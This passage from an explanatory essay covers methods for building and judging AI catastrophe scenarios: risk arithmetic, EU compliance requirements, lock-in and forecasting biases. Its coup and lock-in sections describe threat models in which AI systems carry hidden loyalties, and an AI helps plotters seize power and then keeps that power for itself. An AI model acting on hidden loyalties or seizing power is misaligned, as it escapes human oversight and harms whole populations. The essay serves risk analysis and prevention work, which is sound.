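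The model comes from insurance. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes an average loss ξ, so the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't use the process has only some probability π of thinking of that kind of catastrophe anyway, and on average underestimates the loss by

(1 − π)λξ.

Suppose an attack would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $10 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a 30 percent chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, leave $140 million of that yearly loss out of the estimate.

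The organisers keep the two teams apart so that a frightening story doesn't inflate the estimate of its probability. The writers can describe a terrible attack in detail, and the underwriters can still judge that it would almost never happen. The writers should also include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the loss, so that the scenario suggests a remedy. The organisers then publish the story and the revised estimate, and the writers start again.

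The precedent is American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack, including property damage, business interruption and claims by injured workers. Because the scenario gives a time and a place, insurers can work out which customers it would affect.

However, underwriters in this exercise mainly estimate losses, not the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent only for the easier half of the proposal. As with snapshots, they would also have to estimate the frequency of a class of similar attacks, and somebody would have to define that class.

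The mathematics also relies on two assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, but underwriters with similar training could all make the same mistake. It also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely, but *Dark Speculation* concedes that real attacks may come in clusters after somebody discovers a new method. The paper also concedes that malicious people could learn from the stories, which is a strong reason to keep some of the misuse stories private.

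### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes scenarios part of how companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

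The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. It covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are largely about misuse. For each risk it identifies, a company that signs the code has to:

- write "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail
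- build a risk model on them, using methods that are at least state of the art
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead
- describe the results in a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The code doesn't require a scenario to be a chain or specify how many steps it should have. Jackson and colleagues note that it never defines "state of the art". A company may express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". It has to define its levels of risk by what the model can do, but adding estimates of risk is optional. It could therefore write careful scenarios and still set its limits by capability alone, although it has to take the scenarios into account.

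METR has published a template with example scenarios that developers can adapt, but the code doesn't prescribe the template's wording. Outsiders can't easily tell how detailed the companies' own scenarios are, because the full reports go to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies have to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". In late 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates were still largely limited to measuring capabilities. They also found that published scenarios tended to cover one field, such as cyberattacks, and usually left out part of the path from hazard to harm.

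The AI Office may struggle to judge whether a scenario is out of date. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the latest AI developments, and they recommended creating a foresight unit. Their statement is reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### What short chains miss

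A chain usually shows one attack against one fixed set of defences, but attackers can change their target. In the worked example, if hospitals improve their defences until only 0.5 percent of attempts with the new model succeed, expected successes fall from 0.6 to 0.15 a year. But if the groups switch to water companies, where 1.5 percent of attempts succeed, expected successes fall only to 0.45 a year. The chain about hospitals would show a 75 percent reduction when the reduction for society as a whole is 25 percent.

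Analysts can add the responses of attackers and defenders to the model, which requires more numbers that nobody knows, or they can keep the chains simple and rewrite them often. Participants in the workshop preferred to update a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. They also doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

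Chains also end too soon. The hospital chain stops when patients are turned away, but some of them may die elsewhere, and people may stop trusting hospitals with their records. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", in which a cyberattack leads to riots and then wars, begins roughly where a chain about a cyberattack would end.

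Adding up the damage from separate chains can miss the effects of attacks that coincide. Suppose the hospitals in a region can take in the patients of one closed hospital but not of two. If each chain closes one hospital, then in every chain considered alone, the patients still get treated. A planner should therefore take a few of the most likely chains and ask what would happen if two of them occurred in the same week.

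Finally, analysts tend to build chains from attacks that have already happened. *Dark Speculation* calls this mistake the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. In cybersecurity, many analysts take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. It is a sensible starting point, but it can't include methods that AI has yet to make possible. Jackson and colleagues add that no equivalent catalogue exists for biological weapons or manipulation.

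The lack of biological attacks in recent years is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Murray and colleagues suggest that it puts an upper limit on the risk, but if such attacks happened once every five years on average, there would still be a 14 percent chance of a decade without one. The limit also applies only to the AI models that people had during those years.

### When a longer form helps

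A future history can show timing, which matters when the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders move first. For example, a chain about the ransomware in the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" world could list the barriers but would not show how little time defenders had to strengthen them. A history can also follow several rounds, in which defenders block one route, attackers find another and the defenders run short of money.

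A snapshot is more useful when one change affects many chains at once. In a world like the UK's Open Frontier, where anyone can download capable models and remove their safeguards, the first barrier in the hospital chain disappears and the chance of getting the model's help rises from 50 to 100 percent. This doubles the chance of success with the new model from 2 to 4 percent. Even at 30 attempts a year, the expected number of successes would be 1.2, with a 70 percent chance of at least one. The number of attempts would probably rise too, because developers could no longer close anyone's account.

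An analyst can write such a snapshot first and then recalculate every chain in it. Safeguards that still work in the snapshot, such as monitoring, stronger hospital defences and spare beds, don't depend on the developer's control over its model.

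## Lock-in scenarios

In a lock-in scenario, some condition lasts for centuries or longer, whereas a hospital that closes after a cyberattack usually reopens. A convincing account of how a dictator takes power doesn't show that the dictatorship would last that long. Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. The writer should therefore begin with the end state and explain what keeps it in place, because without that the scenario describes an ordinary dictatorship, however it arose.

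*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Extinction counts, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an endless cycle of boom and bust might too. He also points out that change can still be possible after lock-in. For example, a dictator might be able to change society on any day for a million years but never want to.

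Under this definition, lock-in can be good or bad, whereas *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on threat models for lock-in, uses the word mainly for bad conditions. Under either usage, the scenario writer has to name the feature that lasts. For example, a ruling family's control of the army may be permanent even if its tax policy changes every year.

### What keeps the end state in place

The end state should answer six questions:

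1. Who or what holds power, and over how much of the world?
2. What happens when a ruler dies or an AI system needs replacing?
3. What happens to people who object?
4. What stops outside rivals from interfering?
5. What if the rulers, or the AI systems that serve them, change their minds?
6. What could still end it?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to answer all of these well. Suppose a world government wants to enforce a constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution in detail, including how to apply it to unfamiliar cases, and stores copies around the world. Computers regularly compare the copies and restore any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error in a given place between checks, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five.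 These odds hold only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far apart.

The AI system doesn't age, so it needs no successor. Because other AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and engineers, a mutiny or general strike can't bring the government down. These systems can also watch everyone. Using 2022 prices, Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, one artificial watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow end of that range would reduce the cost to about $19 trillion a year, and a government might need far less surveillance than this.

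It is harder to prevent an AI system from changing its mind, because a system that works in the world has to learn, and learning may alter its goals. For each important decision, the government could start up unaltered copies of the original system, brief them differently and let them argue. It could also ban lines of thought that tend to change the copies' minds, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arise.

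Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storing the values and protecting the institution, but less confident about keeping the AI systems loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They make few claims about whether anyone would want to build such a society.

### Doubts about stability

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that cities, firms and nations don't have to die, yet their values change a lot. Software can last forever too, but in practice it decays. Immortality alone is therefore weak evidence of stability. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

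Unlike a city, an AI system can be restored to an earlier state, which answers part of this objection. But software often fails because the world around it has changed, and an unaltered AI system would have the same problem. Its owners could let it learn, which risks changing its goals, or they could stop the world from changing. The second option is safe only if they have no rivals, because a rival that kept developing its technology would eventually overpower them.

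Lock-in therefore depends heavily on outside rivals. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weaker parts of his argument that this could be the most important century. He thinks technology could remove most past causes of upheaval, such as ageing, natural disasters and rulers' ignorance of what their subjects are doing, but competition between societies might survive. That competition could end if the first developer of advanced AI overpowered everyone else, if the great powers divided up space between them by an enforceable treaty, or if territory in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. A lock-in scenario with two hostile powers should make clear which of these happened.

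### The durability arithmetic

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 1 percent risk of falling each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years, though it would seem secure to anyone living under it. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk *p* has to be about 0.07 percent, from solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5. For a million years, it has to be about one in 1.4 million.

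The writer can split the yearly risk between the answers to the six questions. The figures here are invented:

| Threat | What guards against it | Yearly chance that it ends the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The rulers are digital copies of people, and don't age | 0.01% |
| Dissent | AI systems do all police and military work | 0.02% |
| Outside rivals | A treaty with the one other great power | 0.3% |
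| Changes of mind | Unaltered copies of the original AI review big decisions | 0.1% |
| Accidents | Backups on three continents | 0.02% |

These small risks add up to roughly 0.45 percent a year, which gives the regime about a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Eliminating only the rival power would raise that chance to 22 percent, while eliminating every other threat would raise it only to 5 percent. A scenario that describes surveillance at length but barely mentions foreign relations has probably neglected the most important threat.

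The yearly risk may also fall over time. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then forty, and so on. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade. The regime then has about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever, although it began with the same risk as the regime in the first row of the upper table. But if the risk can't fall below 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting even a thousand years is only 32 percent. MacAskill and Hanson disagree largely about whether such a floor exists.

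Karnofsky, like Finnveden and colleagues, offers a further reason to expect lock-in eventually. A free society could become a permanent dictatorship in any year, and the change could not be reversed. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent each year, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is 63 percent. The argument assumes that permanence is possible. If dictatorships instead collapsed at a rate of 1 percent a year, society would keep moving in and out of dictatorship and would spend only about an eleventh of its time under one.

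### Working backwards

Once the end state is convincing, the writer can look for a route to it by backcasting. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) traces the method to energy planning in the 1970s. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, which is far too short a period for lock-in itself but long enough for the events that lead to it. The writer should therefore work back from the earliest date when all the safeguards are in place, and use the arithmetic to cover the million years after it.

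*Backcasting* (2024), a worksheet published by the UK government, takes officials through the method in an afternoon. It assumes a future they want, so for a catastrophe some of the questions have to be reversed:

1. Describe the end state and what keeps it in place.
2. List how it differs from the present in politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment.
3. Ask what had to happen just before it to make it possible, then what had to happen before that, until you reach the present.
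4. Mark the critical events, without which the end state could not have come about.
5. For each one, ask who could have stopped it, and whether you control it wholly, partly or not at all.
6. Estimate how long stopping it would take, and work out the latest date on which somebody could start.

The worksheet doesn't include the last step, but a catastrophe scenario needs it.

### A coup, told backwards

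Coups have always needed many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and they fail if enough of these people refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could replace these people and so remove their power to stop a coup by refusing. They identify three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems built with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

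Suppose that in 2060 ten people rule a country of 50 million, with an army and police force of machines that obey only them. Working backwards might produce this table:

| Date | Event | What made it possible | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | AI systems loyal to the group start inspecting all others, which completes its safeguards | Control of every data centre in the country | Foreign powers, or a split within the group |
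| 2036 | Machines occupy parliament and obey the group | An army of machines with the same secret loyalty | Hardly anyone in the country |
| January 2035 | Machines outnumber human soldiers | One supplier, and no independent inspection | Parliament and the defence ministry |
| 2032 | The supplier's chief executive has a secret loyalty built into its AI | Three engineers who can alter the training without leaving a record | The company's board and outside auditors |
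| 2030 | The company keeps its best AI for six insiders | No rule that anyone else must have access | The government and the board |

People inside the country can prevent the coup only before January 2035, while human soldiers can still defeat the machines. If inspecting and replacing the machines takes 18 months, the ministry has to start by July 2033. That is more than two years before anything looks like a coup, so the ministry has to inspect military AI routinely rather than wait for evidence of a plot.

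Preventing lock-in has a separate deadline. After 2036, foreign powers might still remove the group, or its members might quarrel. Going by the table, these chances last until 2045, but MacAskill warns that the point of no return may come well before the technology for permanent control exists. If the group is secure enough in 2036 to spend nine years building its safeguards undisturbed, the deadline is 2036, not 2045.

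Working backwards along one path shows only what that path required. The group might instead consist of an elected president and nine ministers, who replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly follow the president's orders. An audit for secret loyalties would then find nothing, and spreading access among several companies might not help if all of them sell to the president. But both paths require military AI that obeys particular people even when they break the law. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders, with inspectors who answer to parliament and the courts, would address both. A writer should work backwards along at least two paths before recommending anything.

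The plotters also have to trust the AI. If it has its own aims, it could help them seize power and then keep that power for itself, resulting in an AI takeover. The preparations could look identical until 2036 whether the plotters or the AI ended up in power.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that people can be too optimistic even when they work backwards (backcasting). In this table, that optimism is most likely to be in the last column. For example, the entry "the company's board" is reassuring only if the board would notice, understand what it had found and act against its own chief executive. DPMC adds that backcasting does little to encourage creative thinking, and recommends identifying a range of futures first.

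### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

A list of end states is much quicker to write, but also much less useful. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible aftermaths of the race to build advanced AI, and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, reduces each to a sentence or so. The book discusses them at more length. In the short list, a few entries hint at what keeps them in place or how they come about, but most do neither. Here are four of them, with the questions that a scenario writer would have to answer:

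| Aftermath | Would it last? | Could the world get there? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia: property rights let humans and superintelligences live in peace | Only if something stops the superintelligences from changing the law | People would have to grant AI systems property rights while they could still refuse |
| Enslaved God: humans confine a superintelligence and use it | Each new controller could use it differently or let it out | Developers would have to confine something more intelligent than themselves |
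| 1984: a human surveillance state bans some AI research | Only if the ban covers every country able to do the research | One state would have to dominate the world, or rivals would have to agree |
| Gatekeeper: a superintelligence prevents anyone from building another | Probably, since it blocks its most dangerous rivals | Its makers would have to get its goal right before a competitor finished |

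The short list also separates futures that could look the same at a given moment but have different histories. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of humans, while in "Descendants" AI replaces them but gives them a graceful exit. A thousand years later, both worlds could contain the same AI systems and no people.

Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to write a more hopeful book, because people who don't think about the future they want are less likely to get it. The list is good for that purpose, but a government that used it to set policy could spend years pursuing a utopia that would collapse within a decade.

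### Lock-in that nobody intends

Some routes to lock-in involve no plotter, although working backwards from a dictatorship naturally suggests one. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. The settlers might be the richest people at the time, with no plan to rule anyone. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after a take-off, since a few hours of the sun's total energy output could probably send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

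Lock-in could also result from many ordinary choices. Parents may one day choose their children's values, and companies already try to choose those of their AI systems. If most of them choose the values that are respectable at the time, each generation will agree with the last. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to think like their elders. Gradual disempowerment could likewise become permanent without anyone wanting it.

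Competition can also lock in a future that nobody planned. Karnofsky describes a galaxy that fills with beings who do little except work and fight for resources, because they outcompete the others. This kind of life would persist even if governments changed.

To catch such cases, a writer can answer the first of the six questions with "nobody" and see whether the end state still holds. Another test is to let one participant defect, such as a family that raises its children to think freely. If society then gradually changes, the condition was fragile. If the family merely loses its influence, the condition did not need a dictator to last.

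### Whose catastrophe?

Few people would object to locking in a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and many would like basic rights to last forever. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may yet achieve something similar if the country wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems enforce institutions based on its constitution. American readers might be more likely than Chinese readers to see that as a triumph.

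A scenario writer also can't judge a locked-in regime by asking its inhabitants, because a future dictator may be able to design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Such a country would need no secret police, and an opinion poll would show complete satisfaction.

Efforts to keep humanity's options open carry a similar danger. MacAskill argues for a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, with limits on how far one country or set of values can dominate in the meantime. Hanson replies that a body powerful enough to impose those limits could also make its own values permanent. A scenario about such a body should therefore cover the same six questions as one about a dictatorship, especially what could still end its rule.

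Judging values over a thousand years is harder still. In the 1550s, Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Either queen might have locked in her church if she could have, and would have thought it reckless to leave the question to her successors. Today's writers may be just as wrong about something, and can't know what it is.

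Scenario writers can at least describe the end state separately from judging it, and list what its inhabitants can still change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. If two worlds have the same laws and equally durable governments, but only one lets its citizens vote those laws out, a writer who can't say which laws are right still has a reason to prefer that world.

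## Judging whether a scenario is coherent and how likely it is

A coherent scenario can still be very unlikely, so a reader has to judge coherence and likelihood separately. Coherence comes first, because there is no need to estimate the likelihood of a scenario that contradicts itself.

### Four checks for coherence

1. Do the quantities fit together?
2. Does each actor have a reason to act as written?
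3. Does every step have enough time?
4. Which details could change without changing the outcome?

Mismatched quantities are usually the easiest fault to find. If a company in a scenario runs two million copies of an AI system and each copy needs a kilowatt, the company needs 2,000 megawatts. If its data centres drew only 500 megawatts a chapter earlier, the writer has to cut the number of copies to 500,000 or explain where the extra power came from. With fewer copies, the inventions the scenario credits to them may also have to come later.

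An actor's reasons have to fit what that actor knows and wants at the time. In the electricity grid story from the first section, the regulator lets the AI system issue orders under 200 megawatts without human approval. That is believable soon after a winter of blackouts, because a slow approval could cause another blackout and the regulator would be blamed. It would be hard to believe if an auditor had already caught the system splitting its orders. The operator's decision to lay off most of its engineers saves money, but a union would probably fight it, so the writer has to explain why the union lost. The AI Futures Project's question about equilibrium extends this check to actors the writer forgot.

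To check the timing, the writer lists the tasks that must happen in order and adds up how long they take. In the grid story, the operator closes its manual control room and lets the engineers go in June 2030, eight months after the regulator's decision. If a safety review takes nine months and the engineers then get six months' notice, they can't leave before January 2031. When the government needs them in September 2031, they would have been gone for only eight months, and many could probably come back. The ending no longer follows, so the writer has to start the story earlier or move the crisis later.

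The last check is to change one detail at a time and see whether the story would still end the same way. It would if the limit were 150 megawatts instead of 200, or if a heatwave replaced the winter blackouts. But if the operator had kept enough engineers to run the grid by hand, the government could have enforced its shutdown order. Doubting that the operator would have laid off so many engineers is therefore a more serious objection to the story than doubting the 200-megawatt limit.

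The same checks work for a snapshot, with two adjustments. Its actors must have a reason to leave things as they are, and there must be enough time before the snapshot's date to build, train or legislate everything in it.

### Why detail lowers probability

If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty steps it is about 12 percent. Adding a detail cannot make a story more probable, because every future that contains the longer story also contains the shorter one. Details that could change without affecting the ending also lower the probability, so it makes sense to remove them before estimating it.

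Ninety percent may also be too high. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studied about 2,000 national security officials and found that statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. If each step in a ten-step scenario had a 58 percent chance of happening, all ten would happen about 0.4 percent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the officials were judging separate statements by intuition, not the steps of a story. But 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

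The usual reply is that one path can be very unlikely while the kind of outcome it leads to is likely. For example, a loss of control might need five stages, each of which could happen in any of four ways. One stage might be an operator losing its skilled staff, through redundancy, retirement, emigration or better job offers. If the four ways are mutually exclusive and each has a 20 percent chance, each stage has an 80 percent chance of happening. Each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible paths then has a chance of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, but their combined chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

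This reply is correct but easy to misuse, because having many paths to an outcome doesn't by itself make the outcome likely. If each way had a 10 percent chance instead of 20, there would still be 1,024 paths, but the chance of losing control would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. There are also many paths on which people keep control. Anyone who defends a takeover scenario this way still has to estimate how likely each stage is to happen, by whatever route.

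### When too many stages mislead

Splitting an argument into many stages can also push the estimate too low, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give anything a 97 percent chance, so they may say 90 instead. Ten stages at 97 percent each give an overall probability of 74 percent, but at 90 percent each they give only 35 percent. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and setting the probability of each a little too low.

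People may also judge each stage as if the earlier ones had not happened. Today's governments would probably refuse to let an AI system run the courts, but the estimate should be about a government that has already handed over its banks, army and tax office, and that government might agree. A list of stages can also treat something as necessary when it has a substitute. In *AI 2027*, China catches up by stealing a model, but it might have caught up by building a better one, so the low probability of that theft shouldn't count fully against a close race.

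Analysts can track such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the chances of others. Jackson and colleagues like these networks because they make the conditions explicit and let analysts update estimates as evidence arrives. But they warn that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers and that large networks are difficult to compute.

Overconfidence makes the estimate for a chain too high, hedging makes it too low, and nobody can say in general which error is larger. One check is to estimate the same outcome twice, once in three broad stages and once in ten narrow ones. If the results are 40 percent and 3 percent, respectively, at least one estimate is wrong, and the estimator can look for a narrow stage that seems nearly certain given the others.

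### Why detailed stories feel likely

Adding detail to a story often makes readers find it more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results in 1983. Their 115 subjects were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, so the subjects rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

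Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route that the first had overlooked. In that case, the first estimate was too low rather than the second too high, which would count in favour of scenarios. But people also make the mistake of rating the more detailed event as more probable when they see both options together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent of another 90 students made this mistake.

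The apparent link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to cause much of the mistake. This matters mainly for future histories, in which each event is supposed to lead to the next. It also means that the second coherence check has a side effect. Tversky and Kahneman found that students ranked it as less likely that a suspect had killed one of his employees than that he had done so to stop the employee from talking to the police. Giving every actor a good motive makes a story more coherent and less probable, but readers may think it more probable.

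Tversky and Kahneman also warned of an opposite error. People tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, compared with an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader of a single takeover story could therefore overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of a takeover by all the other routes. People are much less likely to rate a detailed description as more probable than a general one that includes it when they think about how many cases out of 100 fit each, so a writer can ask readers in how many of 1,000 futures the grid operator loses control, and in how many of those it happens as described.

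Imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely, even without a chain of events leading to it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Having some students also explain the result made no further difference. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. Because students only had to imagine the outcome, the experiments are as relevant to snapshots as to histories.

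### Assuming that the event has happened

Writers who work backwards from a catastrophe treat it as certain, and experiments suggest this helps them think of causes. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good. In a well-known 2007 article, Gary Klein nevertheless made the much stronger claim that the technique improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 percent.

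Later studies tested the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and asks why. Collins describes a 2010 study in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. In a 2016 study, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a premortem found more risks than teams that brainstormed, counting only the risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible.

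These results support using backcasting to find routes to a catastrophe, but not to judge how likely the catastrophe is. If picturing Carter's victory made it seem more likely, explaining how an AI takeover came about may well make the takeover seem more likely too.

### Do several scenarios cure overconfidence?

Planners often recommend using several contrasting scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker argued in 1993 that this works by setting one bias against another. A coherent story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it is, which counteracts people's tendency to place too much confidence in the future they already expected.

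Two later studies cast doubt on this. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave people zero, one or two scenarios before they made forecasts. In three field experiments, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, asked experts on American freight transport to judge investments that planning agencies were actually considering.

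| Study | Who took part | Result | Comparison group without scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Business students forecasting figures such as profit margins | They widened the ranges around their forecasts | No |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 students forecasting up to 50 years ahead | Confidence rose, and two conflicting scenarios raised it as much as one | Yes |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Experts judging 15 investments for a port | Average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after | No |

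The disagreement may arise partly because the researchers measured different things. Someone can widen a range from "10 to 12 percent" to "5 to 20 percent" and, with good reason, feel more confident in it. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both confidence and uncertainty. Confidence rose after any scenario, while uncertainty depended on the number and type of scenarios. Anyone who wants to know whether a set of scenarios has broadened a minister's view should therefore ask the minister for ranges rather than how confident they feel.

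The average at the port stayed steady even though almost 70 percent of the individual judgements changed. Each expert had first worked through a single scenario, and the changes tended to fit that scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in it, they became more favourable 63 percent of the time. When the investment was wasteful in it, they became less favourable 69 percent of the time. An official who has read only one AI scenario may likewise come to favour policies that suit it.

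After people at a federal agency had seen all the scenarios, the share of their recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65 to 50 percent. Phadnis and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that a day of discussion alone would have had the same effect.

A second scenario can also distort how people read the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Their forecasts were more extreme if they had also seen the opposite scenario, although it should not have affected their forecast. Presenting a utopian AI scenario alongside a catastrophic one might likewise lead readers to exaggerate both.

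The port study is most relevant to snapshots, because its scenarios were made by crossing two or more axes. Kuhn and Sniezek used descriptions of how a quantity might change, which are closer to short histories. None of the experiments on imagining, explaining or comparing futures involved an AI catastrophe. The effects could be stronger for that subject, because people have less experience to correct a vivid story, or weaker among readers who have already made up their minds. In the port study, experts who were certain beforehand changed 37 percent of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71 percent overall.

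### Forecast questions at branch points

A probability after every sentence would make a story hard to read, so writers can instead publish separate forecast questions about its branch points. For the grid story, a question might be, "Will the national regulator allow an AI system to issue orders to the grid without human approval before 1 January 2030?" Forecasters can answer it without reading the story, so the storytelling doesn't sway their estimates. On that date, everyone can see who was right and which branch the world has taken. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar observable tests for when planners should reconsider their assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

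However, the questions that are easiest to settle may have little to do with the catastrophe, as the early record of *AI 2027* illustrates. Answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Even when the definition stayed the same, different phrasing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

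### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some other event happens first. Sarma and colleagues recommend this form because it connects a forecast to a choice. For example, a minister could compare how likely a serious AI accident is with and without strict oversight.

Unfortunately, the difference between the two figures is not necessarily the effect of the oversight. In this invented example, AI turns out to be dangerous in half of all possible futures, and governments are more likely to adopt oversight when they see signs of danger. Oversight halves the chance of an accident in both kinds of future:

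| | Chance that the government adopts oversight | Accident risk with oversight | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Both together | 50% | 16% | 11% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would give an accident a 16 percent chance if the government adopts oversight and 11 percent if it doesn't. A careless minister would conclude from these figures that oversight causes accidents. To avoid this mistake, forecasters can estimate the chance of an accident if the government adopted oversight for an unrelated reason, such as a coalition deal. Bayesian networks can also help, because the mathematics Jackson and colleagues describe distinguishes between observing an event and deliberately causing it.

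Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade. If the government never adopts oversight, nobody finds out whether the 16 percent estimate was right. Such forecasts work best for conditions that will probably arise somewhere soon, and worst for the rare decisions that most catastrophe scenarios depend on.

### No probabilities at all

A writer can also leave probabilities out. This suits an exercise where officials must respond to a crisis, since they could use a low number as an excuse not to try. It also avoids false precision about events whose likelihood nobody knows how to estimate. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argues that risk assessors should go beyond probability and learn to expect surprises. He tested an adapted method in a controlled experiment in which people assigned extreme values to groups of driving forces. The wording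 of the instructions varied, for example between what was "probable" and what was "plausible".

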